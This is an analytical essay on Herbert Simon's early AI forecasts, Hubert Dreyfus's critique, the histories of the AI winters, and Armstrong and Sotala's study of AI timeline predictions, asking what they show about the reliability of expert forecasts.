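# Herbert Simon's AI forecasts as evidence on the reliability of expert timelines

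## What Simon forecast, and what happened

Herbert Simon (1916–2001) was an American economist, political scientist and psychologist who helped found the field of artificial intelligence (AI). Between 1957 and 1965 he published several forecasts of what computers would soon be able to do. The best known are that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years and that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty. Neither happened by its deadline. Later writers have often cited these forecasts as evidence that AI experts are poor at predicting when AI capabilities will arrive. How well the forecasts support that conclusion depends on exactly what Simon said and how strictly his forecasts are judged.

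Simon taught for most of his career at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, later Carnegie Mellon University. He did his early work on computers with Allen Newell, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, and the programmer Cliff Shaw. The IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon* credits the three with the first heuristic programs, which use rules of thumb to shorten a search without guaranteeing that it succeeds. Simon and Newell shared the 1975 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Simon received the Nobel prize in economics in 1978.

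### The address of November 1957

On 14 November 1957, Simon gave the banquet address at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) is the printed version, presented as joint work. Simon told the audience, who applied mathematics to management, that they had so far dealt only with well-structured problems, which can be put into numbers and solved by a known method. Most executive decisions are ill-structured. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, is looking for words, and nobody has an algorithm for that. Simon held that heuristic programs would make these problems tractable too.

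The economics blog Conversable Economist reprints long stretches of the address, including Simon's evidence. He admitted that working examples were "still very few". The fullest example was the Logic Theorist, the program that he, Newell and Shaw had written to find proofs of theorems in Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. It compared its present position with the goal and picked steps that reduced the difference. Another program had learned to tell two printed characters apart. One designed small electric motors to a customer's specification, one played a fair game of checkers, and several could play chess at a basic level. At the University of Illinois, the ILLIAC computer was composing music, and "a competent judge" had told Simon that the result was aesthetically interesting.

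From these programs, and from the speed of research, Simon drew four forecasts. Within ten years:

1. a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition";
2. a digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
3. a digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
4. most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs.

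He then made the larger claim that machines "that think, that learn, and that create" already existed, and that in "a visible future" the range of problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". That is a forecast of something close to human-level AI, but it has no date, so nobody can mark it as early or late. A writer in The New York Review of Books called the ambition as absurd after twenty-five years as it had been at the start, which is a judgement about feasibility rather than timing.

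### "Any work that a man can do"

In a different text, Simon gave a date, writing that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date the sentence to 1965, the year of his book *The Shape of Automation*. Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original sources of many early forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. The deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985, depending on the edition, and the forecast failed in either case.

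In the sentences around it, which matter more, Simon was discussing what jobs people would keep. His answer rested on comparative advantage, the principle that work goes to whoever is *relatively* best at it. In "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", an essay of the same year, he gave an example in which computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic and a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. An hour of machine time then replaces a thousand hours of human work if spent on arithmetic, but only a hundred if spent on dictation. A firm with limited machine time will use it for arithmetic, so the share of bookkeepers on the staff falls and the share of stenographers rises, even though the computer is faster than both. Simon expected people to keep jobs that involve rough terrain, some kinds of unprogrammed problem solving, and face-to-face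 service.

Muehlhauser concludes that it "isn't so clear" that Simon had human-level AI in mind. The context rules out one common reading, that Simon expected human jobs to be gone by 1985, but it does much less to weaken the claim about capability. In the passage itself, Simon separates what machines will be able to do "technologically" from what people will go on doing "economically", and his stenographer example works only if the machine can already take dictation. Elsewhere in the essay on the corporation, he predicted just as boldly that firms would have the technical means of "substituting machines for any and all human functions in organizations" in "much less than twenty-five years". Of duplicating the brain's capacity for solving problems and handling information, he wrote that "it would be surprising if it were not accomplished within the next decade", that is, by 1970. He did add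 that engineers were much further from replacing the eyes, the hands and the legs, which is hard to reconcile with "any work".

A letter that Simon sent to The New York Review of Books in May 1966, replying to the economist Robert Heilbroner's review of his book, better supports Muehlhauser's doubt. Simon insisted that economic institutions, not technology, set the level of employment. He expected average annual incomes of $14,000 in 1986 and $28,000 in 2006, which is growth of about 3.5 per cent a year. That is an odd forecast from someone who thinks machines will soon match people at everything, at least if such machines are as later writers picture them. Perhaps he meant something narrower by "any work", or perhaps he had not thought through what it implied.

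His forecasts about work have done well. In *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002), the economist Richard Langlois judged that the predictions in the essay on the corporation "hold up remarkably well". Simon had expected machines to take over routine, well-defined tasks, and people to move into maintenance, design, managing exceptions, and personal service. Langlois recognised the service economy in that list. He explained that a fast production line works only while its surroundings stay predictable, so firms put people between the line and the outside world to handle irregularities.

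This success is not evidence for Simon's forecast about capability, because two different outcomes would have led people to concentrate in flexible work. Simon argued that machines would become better than people at everything, but by a smaller margin at flexible tasks. People would also have concentrated in flexible work if machines could not do it at all, which is roughly what happened. Langlois himself distinguished the more strident AI predictions from the ones he was praising.

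### The outcomes

Several of the forecasts contain words like "important" or "considerable", so the score depends on who is judging. The table gives a strict reading, which requires what Simon wrote to have happened exactly as worded, and a generous one, which accepts the closest thing that happened.

| Forecast | Deadline | Strict reading | Generous reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess champion | 1967 | Missed; happened in 1997 | Missed; happened in 1997 |
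| Important new theorem | 1967 | Missed; happened in 2026 | Missed; happened in 1996 |
| Music that critics value | 1967 | Missed; no clear date since | Met by the deadline |
| Psychological theories as programs | 1967 | Missed; never true of "most" | Missed; about ten years late |
| Any human work | 1980 or 1985 | Missed; still not true | Missed; true of much mental work in the 2020s |

Simon's chess forecast has the clearest outcome. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games in 1997, forty years after the forecast rather than within the ten Simon had allowed. In June 1994, three years before the match, Simon told the journalist Doug Stewart in *OMNI INTERVIEW* (Stewart, 1994) that he had been off "by a factor of four" and that it would take forty years. This second forecast was exactly right.

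His "alibi", as he called it, was that he had expected the excitement of the field to bring a huge increase in work on computer chess, which never came. He seems to have blamed the slowness of the early machines elsewhere, in a dialogue that *Astrobiology Magazine* put together from his earlier statements and Vox (2003) reposted in *Article*. The source is weak, but the two explanations are hard to reconcile: if the machines were too slow, more people working on them in the 1960s would not have produced a champion. The winning method was also quite different from the one he had in mind. Simon told Stewart that grandmasters seldom consider more than a hundred possibilities at once, while the best chess computer of 1994 could look at 50 million positions before a move.

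Simon's forecast about a theorem is hard to judge because of the word "important". In October 1996 EQP, a program written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, settled a question that the mathematician Herbert Robbins had posed in the 1930s, about whether three equations capture all the laws of Boolean algebra. Marciszewski (1997), in *Introductory Comment to Pages concerning the Solution of Robbins Problem*, ranked this among the most important events in automated reasoning, but that does not make the theorem important in mathematics. Argonne National Laboratory's *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times* lists a few theoretical applications of the theorem and no practical ones. A strict judge could also object that EQP proved a statement people had already guessed, whereas Simon had said "discover and prove".

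Neither objection applies to the result of May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *The Decoder* reported that month, in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. Mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true, so the model discovered that it was false as well as proving it. If this result is the one that fulfils Simon's forecast, he was 58 or 59 years early.

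Simon thought his forecast about music had come true. He told Stewart that he had played records of the *ILLIAC Suite* and the *Computer Cantata* to several professional musicians without saying what they were, and that they had found the music aesthetically interesting. "I didn't say it had to be great music," he added. But he had said that *critics* would accept it as having *considerable* aesthetic value, and in 1994 he quoted himself as having promised only "music of aesthetic interest". The competent judge had already called the ILLIAC's music "aesthetically interesting" in 1957, so by the test Simon applied in 1994, the forecast was already true when he made it.

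Simon conceded that in his psychology forecast one "could quibble about the word most", but the forecast was further off than that suggests. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, went through the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, a likely early adopter, and found that as late as 1969 it ran no simulations of thinking. In 1965–66 the center used its computer for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. Simon recalled that in his own department, he and his colleagues had research money for simulation from about 1961, but most of the younger psychologists they tried to recruit "did not become believers". The idea of the mind as a kind of computer spread from the late 1970s, once psychologists had personal computers. One could call the forecast ten years late if that idea counts as "qualitative statements about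 the characteristics of computer programs", but most theories in psychology never took the form Simon predicted.

Simon's forecast that machines would be able to do "any work" is still unfulfilled in December 2026, more than forty years after either deadline. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI and a friend of Simon's, wrote in the *Herbert Simon* chapter of *This Could Be Important* that it had not happened in twenty years or in fifty. The gap has narrowed a great deal since then, and AI systems now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But even in programming, where they are strongest, they cannot do all the work a person can. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent on FrontierCode 2.0, a test from the company Cognition that grades AI-written changes on whether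 a project's maintainer would accept them.

### Bellman's objection and Simon's defence

The first attack came within months, well before the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took up the forecasts. Richard Bellman, a RAND mathematician who had invented the optimisation method called dynamic programming, wrote to the journal in March 1958. In his *Letter to the Editor* (1958), he offered forecasters an ironic "Principle of Optimism": "Never make negative predictions." His serious complaint, as quoted by Gigerenzer and Goldstein, was that it is "irresponsible" to say that machines think, learn and create without carefully stating what those words mean.

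Simon and Newell replied in the same issue. Their *Letter to the Editor* (1958) summarized Bellman's charges as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and addressed each in turn. They stood by their vocabulary, saying they used the words to mean "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans".

Nobody could show in 1958 that the forecasts were incorrect. Bellman's objection to undefined words has held up better, and it applies to the forecasts as much as to "think". If Simon had named the critics, or said which kind of theorem would count, he could not have claimed in 1994 that three of the four forecasts had succeeded. Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019) counts only one of the same four as having come true, in the 1990s.

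Simon never retreated from his predictions. In September 1998, sixteen months after Deep Blue's victory, the computer scientist William Rapaport emailed him to ask where he had published the one about chess (*citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Rapaport and Simon, 1998). Simon sent the reference within about an hour and added that he regarded the predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He said he would make them again in the equivalent position, for the same reasons.

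If Simon meant "successful" as accurate, his defence fails. The three successes he claimed depend on softened wording for music, a generous reading of "most" for psychology, and a theorem he did not name to Stewart. McCorduck, who was fond of him and had heard his explanations at first hand, found them "not entirely convincingly" argued. If he meant that he had seen where the field was going, he has a fair case. Computers later beat the chess champion and proved new theorems, and psychologists came to describe thinking as information processing, all of which many educated people would have ruled out when he made the forecasts. But a forecast that is thirty years off is little help to someone who wants to know when something will happen, even if it gets the direction right.

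Simon's remark about making the same forecasts again is more interesting, because it concerns his reasoning rather than the results. A forecast can be sensible on the evidence and still fail. But his excuse for the chess forecast counts against him here. If the forecast depended on a surge of effort, it was conditional, and he did not state the condition in 1957.

### Error and overconfidence

Simon made several optimistic errors, in which the date he forecast came before the event. Overconfidence is a different error, that of giving forecasts more certainty than their success rate warrants. Someone who says "within ten years" but means a 50% chance should be wrong about half the time. Simon attached no probabilities to the four forecasts, so one can only ask how surprising his record would be at different levels of confidence.

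On the strict reading, all four forecasts failed. If we assume they were independent, one failing did not make the others more or less likely to fail. If Simon was 90 per cent sure of each, the chance of missing all four was then 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, which is low enough to show overconfidence in almost anyone. If he was 50 per cent sure of each, the chance was 0.5⁴, or 1 in 16, which would be only mild bad luck.

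How the forecasts are scored matters nearly as much. Simon counted three successes out of four. A forecaster who was rightly 90 per cent sure of each forecast would do that badly or worse about a third of the time, so that score is little evidence of overconfidence. The chance of two or fewer successes is about 5 per cent.

The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that the forecasts were independent. Simon based all four on the same handful of programs and on the belief that heuristic search, having worked on logic and checkers, would also work on harder problems. If the forecasts depended entirely on that belief, they would all succeed or fail together, and four misses would be little more evidence than one. In that case, 90 per cent confidence in each forecast would be 90 per cent confidence in the belief, and the chance of four misses would be 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 10,000.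 At 50 per cent confidence, it would be 1 in 2.

The truth probably lies between these extremes, and closer to the single miss. The forecasts did not all fail for the same technical reason, since psychologists held back partly because their computers were so troublesome. But that delay closely resembles the one Simon used to excuse his chess forecast. In both cases he had expected other researchers to rush into the field, and they did not.

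Simon came closest to stating a probability in the 1960 essay, where he wrote that it would be "surprising" if machines did not match the brain's problem-solving within a decade. Those words express high confidence, and machines did not match it in that time. This is stronger evidence of overconfidence than the four famous forecasts, but it is still only one miss, and a well-calibrated forecaster who is 90 per cent sure will be wrong one time in ten.

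## Dreyfus and the histories of the AI winters

One forecaster's misses are weak evidence about experts in general. Simon's gained weight because later writers put them at the start of a longer story, in which AI researchers have an early success, promise too much, run into difficulties and then lose their funding. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus told most of that story in 1965, two years before Simon's first deadlines. Historians added the loss of funding, and they use the term "AI winters" for periods when money for AI and belief in it fell sharply.

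### The pattern Dreyfus described

Dreyfus taught philosophy at MIT. Brey (2001) recounts that the RAND Corporation recruited him through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at RAND, to evaluate the AI research that Newell and Simon were leading. Dreyfus (1965) quoted all four of Simon's ten-year forecasts in the opening pages of *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. He hoped that researchers would meet in November 1967 "to measure their vision against reality". He conceded that it was too early for a final score but thought one could already see how the work was going.

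Work on the chess program was going badly. Newell, Shaw and Simon had not finished debugging it when they described it in 1958, and in October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves. The three also wrote in 1958 that producing the important theorem and the music Simon had forecast would take only "moderate extrapolation" from existing programs.

Dreyfus found a similar pattern elsewhere. The Logic Theorist had proved 38 of the 52 theorems its makers chose for it, and a successor, the General Problem Solver, could do simple puzzles. But by the end of 1962, Newell admitted that most of the problems in organising such programs remained at least partly unsolved. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, had predicted in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they were not. In machine translation, researchers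 quickly built mechanical dictionaries. Five government agencies then spent about $16 million over ten years, and the main result was a better understanding of how complicated syntax and meaning are.

Dreyfus summed this up as "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties". His fourth area, pattern recognition, does not really fit, since he admitted it had no simple early successes.

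### Why he expected more of the same

Dreyfus thought that the easy and hard parts of a task call for different kinds of thinking. A chess player first notices something important, such as an undefended rook, and only then works through the possible moves in that part of the board. Dreyfus called these steps "zeroing in" and "counting out". Computers could only count out, which is enough for a small game, but in chess the number of continuations grows exponentially and soon becomes too large for the machine to search. People avoid the problem, he argued, because they stay dimly aware of the whole board while attending to one part of it.

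He described two other abilities that he thought programs lacked: seeing which features of a problem are essential, and tolerating ambiguity. He also tried to show that a program would get stuck without all three:

- To bet on a horse, a program might need to know that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just fought with the owner. Nobody can list every fact of this kind in advance.
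- To plan its work on a problem, a program must already be able to tell essential steps from inessential ones. If a second program makes that distinction, it needs a third to guide it, and so on.
- To fix exactly what one word means, a program must first fix the meanings of the words around it, which depend in turn on the first word. People escape the circle by leaving meanings a little vague.

If Dreyfus was right, each success in AI would encourage another bad forecast, because programmers start with problems that a computer can solve by "counting out" (checking alternatives one by one) and assume the rest are similar. He compared them to a man who climbs a tree and claims progress towards the moon. On his account, they could expect further success with rote association and with simple formal systems such as logic and checkers, but little with chess and none with everyday language.

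### Where he was right and where he overreached

Dreyfus was right that chess was much further off than Simon thought, and about how much trouble ambiguity would cause. But he also concluded that "the boundary is near", that researchers could for the time being do nothing directly towards building intelligent machines, and that such machines would take an entirely different kind of computer. Deep Blue was a digital computer, and it won by counting out moves on a scale that Dreyfus had not thought would be enough.

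The mathematician Seymour Papert, a colleague at MIT, wrote a furious reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). Dreyfus had accused Simon of hiding his difficulties, citing a 1962 article that he said made the chess forecast seem nearly fulfilled. Papert pointed out that the article was about people following a set of rules, not about a computer. Four months after the article, Simon's own group called the existing chess programs "mediocre" in a paper that Dreyfus himself quoted. Papert also caught Dreyfus cutting off a quotation from the mathematician Norbert Wiener just before Wiener said that chess programs "commit absurdities". Papert clearly has the stronger case on the charge of dishonesty, but that doesn't settle whether Simon's forecast was any good.

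Papert also arranged for Dreyfus to play a new chess program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT. Dreyfus lost, and a computing newsletter printed the game beside his remark that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". He protested that he had been stating a fact about 1965, not making a prediction. He had a point about the wording, but he had also said that the boundary was near, and Greenblatt's program was soon playing respectable tournament chess.

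Later writers have disagreed sharply about Dreyfus. Muehlhauser came away from Pamela McCorduck's history of AI with the impression that Dreyfus argued badly, was misinformed about the field and deserved to be ignored. Daniel Crevier wrote in his 1993 history that "time has proven the accuracy and perceptiveness of some of Dreyfus's comments", and thought researchers might have acted on them sooner if Dreyfus had been less aggressive. Muehlhauser had expected to agree with McCorduck, because he had low hopes for a critic who had written a dissertation on Heidegger. After reading Dreyfus's report, he judged its criticisms "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons", though he did not set out his case in detail.

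Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, came to a similar view, but thought that Dreyfus had pushed his predictions to extremes. Muehlhauser takes Dreyfus's phrase "digital computers" as loose shorthand for computers programmed in the style of the 1960s, while Armstrong and his co-authors take it literally. Dreyfus's text mostly supports the literal reading. He accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate a brain, but he thought this was hopeless in practice, and he wrote that machines able to handle everyday situations "could not be digital computers".

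Neural networks have since made both Dreyfus's insight and his mistake easier to see. Wollowski (2024), in a set of teaching slides titled *Alchemy and AI*, noted that these networks outperform people in three of Dreyfus's four areas, all except problem solving. Even that exception looks doubtful after the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in 2026. Dreyfus had said that progress in the other areas would have to wait for a breakthrough in pattern recognition, and this is close to what happened. AlphaGo Zero, for example, uses pattern recognition to evaluate Go positions. But Dreyfus doubted that digital computers could achieve such a breakthrough, and these networks run on digital computers.

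Armstrong and colleagues think that people in 1965 had good reason to doubt Dreyfus, since he was an outsider contradicting the experts on the strength of his own judgement. They argue only that computer scientists should have become less certain and watched to see whether the cycle he described continued. This lesson is modest, but people could have followed it at the time.

### What the historians concluded

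Muehlhauser counts Simon's sentence about "any work that a man can do" among the most commonly quoted early AI forecasts. The histories he read agree that the field's founders were too optimistic but differ on the lesson.

Crevier concludes that researchers learned from the experience. The older ones realised in the 1970s that "their schedule had been way ahead of reality", and some later warned younger colleagues against overclaiming. If he is right, the forecasts of the 1960s are a poor guide to later experts' forecasts, because the later experts knew how the earlier predictions had turned out.

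In 1983, McCorduck and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum traced the optimism to the founders' mistaken belief that whoever understood great chess playing would have reached "the core of human intellectual behavior". This mistake helps explain why Simon put chess first, and why a computer's eventual victory at chess did not bring human-level AI much closer.

Nils Nilsson, an early AI researcher, described how the field turned to programs with narrow expertise in the 1970s because building general intelligent systems had proved "very hard". In their textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig come closest to the familiar story of hope and disappointment. They call the years from 1952 to 1969 "Early enthusiasm, great expectations" and the years from 1966 to 1973 "A dose of reality".

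### Did broken promises cause the first winter?

Machine translation is the best example of a broken promise followed by a funding cut. Anthony Oettinger, who built the first mechanical dictionary, blamed "over-zealous propagandists" for spreading the idea of fully automatic, high-quality translation. In 1966 an advisory committee of the US National Academy of Sciences found that "there has been no machine translation of general scientific text". According to Russell and Norvig, the US government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects. Simon had little to do with this, since none of his four forecasts was about translation and the cut came a year before they were due.

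Research on neural networks lost its funding because of a mathematical result, not because of what anyone had promised. In 1969 Papert and Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, published a book proving that simple neural networks could not do certain things. Russell and Norvig say that funding soon fell to almost nothing.

In Britain, the government relied on a 1973 report by James Lighthill when it decided to end support for AI research at all but two universities. The order of events fits the story about overpromising, but it also fits a government cutting a field simply because it had achieved little.

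The case is even weaker for American defence funding, which also fell around 1973. The Mansfield Amendment had required DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to favour projects with a clear military purpose over basic research. That rule would have hurt AI laboratories even if Simon had never made a forecast.

The 1970s may not have been much of a winter. Nilsson acknowledged that the amendment and the Lighthill report caused difficulties for basic research, but he described roughly 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes" and said "the promise of important applications" had kept overall funding up. McCorduck reports that the computer scientist Danny Hillis remembered finding the MIT laboratory in "explosive growth" in 1974 and did not notice the problems getting harder until a few years later.

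### The warning of 1984

AI researchers were using the phrase "AI winter" before the best-known one arrived. In 1984 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel on whether expectations had risen too high, and McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) published the transcript as *The Dark Ages of AI*. The panel's chair, Drew McDermott of Yale, described a worst case for the next five years, though he did not think it likely. In it, the Pentagon's Strategic Computing Initiative would collapse, Japan would abandon its project to build intelligent computers, every start-up would fail, and researchers would rename their projects to get funding.

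Much of what the 1984 warning described happened. The Wikipedia article *AI winter*, in a copy from 2014, lists the collapse in 1987 of the market for Lisp machines, computers built to run the programming language AI researchers favoured. In 1988 the Strategic Computing Initiative cancelled new spending on AI. The article also credits Minsky with giving the warning, although he is not among the speakers in the panel's transcript.

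Nobody on the panel mentioned Simon. Roger Schank, also of Yale, recalled that ten years earlier a colleague, Eugene Charniak, had told him he was promising too much. Schank had replied that he thought he could do it all in ten years. "It's been ten years," he told the panel. "I haven't done them." He now worried that large companies were setting up AI groups staffed by people who had barely studied the subject, and that when these groups produced less than expected, the companies' presidents would complain to senior officials at the Defense Department.

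John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon doubted that disappointment leads to cuts. He thought customers who got something useful, even if it was less than they had hoped for, would learn what the technology could do and keep paying for it. Ron Ohlander of DARPA gave this some support, saying that most of the agency's AI programme had survived when it cut speech recognition research in the 1970s. But he knew this only second-hand, and he also put the chances of another such cut at "nil" four years before the Strategic Computing Initiative stopped its new spending.

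The AI winter that followed the 1980s boom is better evidence than the 1970s that inflated expectations can end in a collapse. But Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge to a narrow job, rather than human-level AI. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Its troubles show how badly investors can misjudge a market, but they are only weak evidence about whether scientists can predict when a capability will arrive.

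### Using the story against later forecasts

Muehlhauser began his study partly because he had encountered the argument that AI has been repeatedly overhyped, and that today's projections are therefore probably too optimistic as well. This argument takes the outside view, judging a new forecast by the record of earlier ones. Simon is an obvious example because he was eminent and his forecasts did not come true by the dates he gave.

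The best reply is that the early forecasts failed under conditions that no longer hold. Papert made a version of this reply in 1968, when he complained that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. One of the chess programs that Dreyfus dismissed ran on an IBM 704. By Muehlhauser's figures, a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is 2.9 million times as fast as that computer.

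This reply shows that early failures do not mean that later forecasts will fail, but it gives no reason to believe any particular date. In 1968, someone could have used it equally well to defend a forecast of human-level AI by 1980. A critic who cites Simon against a present-day forecaster has to show that the two share a fault. Dreyfus suggested looking for the fault of assuming, after success with the easy part of a problem, that the rest is similar. He made much the same mistake in reverse when he took the failures of a few small programs as a sign that AI was near its limit.

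## Armstrong and Sotala's study of 95 predictions

Simon's case is weak evidence on its own, but Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined many forecasts of human-level AI together in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. Stuart Armstrong worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Kaj Sotala at the Singularity Institute, soon renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They reported that experts' dates looked just like non-experts' dates, and also like those of forecasts that had already failed, which would make Simon a typical case rather than an unlucky one. Both comparisons turned out to be faulty, though other parts of the study have held up.

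### From 257 statements to 95 dates

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature on behalf of the Singularity Institute and gathered 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The rest gave no date, and some were arguments that human-level AI is impossible.

Forecasters express their dates in very different ways, so Armstrong reduced each forecast to a single year. Armstrong, in *AI timeline prediction data*, published his rules and the spreadsheet, and invited other people to try their own versions. His rules were:

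- for a range of years, take the midpoint, rounded down;
- for a year with a 50 per cent probability attached, take that year;
- for a survey, take the answer of the median expert;
- for a forecast of something slightly below or well above human level, with no other date given, take its date unchanged.

Phrases such as "within thirty years" could mean either a range or an end date, so he read extracts from the sources and judged each case individually.

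Simon's "within twenty years" is a phrase of this kind. Armstrong and Sotala do not discuss him, but under their rules his forecast, counted from 1960, gives 1980 if read as an end date and 1970 if read as a range. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, gives a more extreme example in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. Under the same rules, "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could be dated fifty years apart, though the speakers probably meant much the same.

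Simon's four forecasts of 1957 would not qualify for the study's 95 predictions, because each concerns a single milestone rather than human-level AI. His remark about "a visible future" would not qualify either, because it has no date. At most one or two of his statements could count, too few to change any of the results.

### Why they expected poor forecasts

Apart from their data, Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to expect AI predictions to be poor. Psychologists including James Shanteau, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein have found that experts' performance depends heavily on the kind of task. Experts do well when the task repeats, when they can break it into parts, and above all when they soon find out whether they were right, as a weather forecaster does by the next evening.

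Someone forecasting human-level AI is predicting a unique event, involving a machine that nobody has built, and may well retire before finding out whether the forecast was right. The only clear advantage Armstrong and Sotala could find was that people expect errors in such forecasts and allow for them. They added that forecasters could improve their forecasts by breaking the problem into parts, or by making short-term predictions to test their judgement, but that surprisingly few did so.

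Simon's two chess forecasts fit this account. The first failed, and he had almost no results to learn from when he made it. By the time he made the second, which came true, computers had been playing in tournaments for decades. The second was also much easier, since it looked only three years ahead.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", which is progress that comes from hard work and money, from "insight", which requires a new idea. People can forecast grind fairly well. Video games, for example, often come out late, but seldom extremely late. Many forecasters had argued that AI would arrive once computers matched some measure of the brain's power, which treats the problem as pure grind. Armstrong and Sotala accepted such arguments only from people who could show that no new ideas were needed, and few had tried.

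Armstrong and Sotala's example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. People had little to go on except the conjecture's age, which suggested that a proof was not close. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found by working with the company's AI model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day.

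The mathematics of 2012 gave no indication that the proof would come in 2026, so the example still holds in one respect. But the inventor Ray Kurzweil had long predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires it to converse as convincingly as a person. Anyone who believed him, and who thought such a machine would also be good at mathematics, could have guessed the decade of the proof without knowing the idea behind it. People forecasting AI itself in 2012 could not reason this way, because they had no more capable machine to supply the ideas they were missing.

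Chess is a problem for the claim that grind is predictable. Deep Blue's victory was a clear case of grind, yet Simon got the date wrong because, by his own account, he had misjudged how much work people would put in. Forecasters can predict when grind will succeed only if they can also predict how much effort will go into it.

### What the 95 dates looked like

The predicted dates varied widely, and two experts' forecasts were often fifty years apart. Seven forecasts put human-level AI after 2100.

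Of the 62 forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala labelled "expert", 21 (34 per cent) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. They called this weak evidence that experts prefer dates in that range. A common explanation is that a forecaster who says "twenty years" gets credit for working on something important and will have moved on before anyone can check. On the end-date reading, Simon's forecast falls in the middle of the range.

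Armstrong and Sotala found the comparison with non-experts "more damning", because 13 of those 33 forecasts (39 per cent) fell in the same interval. They suspected that both groups used similar psychological shortcuts. Even taken at face value, these figures are weak evidence that the two groups forecast alike. With groups of 62 and 33, the standard error of the difference between the two percentages is about ten points, so a real difference of fifteen or twenty points could easily have gone undetected.

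Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau law, the suspicion that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's likely date of death for 55 forecasts, and only 12 of these (22 per cent) placed AI within five years of that date. AI Impacts later found almost no correlation between forecasters' ages and how far ahead they placed AI (r = −0.017), whereas the law implies that older people should give shorter timelines. Simon does not fit the law either. He was 63 or 64 at his deadline of 1980 and lived until 2001.

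### The "expert" column

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the study's published spreadsheet did not record who was an expert. Its "expert authority" column was one of eight that recorded how a forecaster had arrived at a date, alongside columns for methods such as causal models, philosophical arguments and the outside view. The "expert authority" label was applied to 62 forecasts and not to the other 33, the same numbers as in Armstrong and Sotala's paper. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the column.

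An expert who trusted intuition would normally count as an "expert", as would an amateur who relied on what experts said. But an AI researcher who offered a model or an argument would count as a "non-expert". Marcus Hutter, who works on the mathematical theory of AI, counted as a non-expert, while the magazine journalist Brad Darrach counted as an expert. Five people, including Kurzweil, appeared in both groups because they had explained their reasoning on some occasions and not on others.

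The labels still carry some information, since Grace found only about ten obviously dubious ones among the 95, although she had other doubts about thirty more. But the comparison can no longer be used to answer the question Armstrong and Sotala asked. At best it shows that forecasters who gave reasons chose much the same dates as those who did not, and Grace thought the two groups were too mixed together to support even that with much confidence.

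Armstrong then reanalysed the data, separating researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), who aim directly at human-level AI, from other AI researchers.

| Group | AI 10 to 25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong warned that the data were "incredibly sparse", and the percentages are consistent with groups of just 13, 22, 15 and 8 people. He still saw a clear tendency to choose dates 10 to 25 years ahead in every group but the last. That seems overstated for the AI researchers outside AGI, since only about a quarter of them chose a date in that range and nearly as many put AI more than 75 years away.

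The table contains no information about accuracy, so it does not show that AI researchers forecast better than other people. But it removes the reason for thinking that they forecast in the same way. The apparent differences between groups may be real or the result of small samples.

### Why failed forecasts look short

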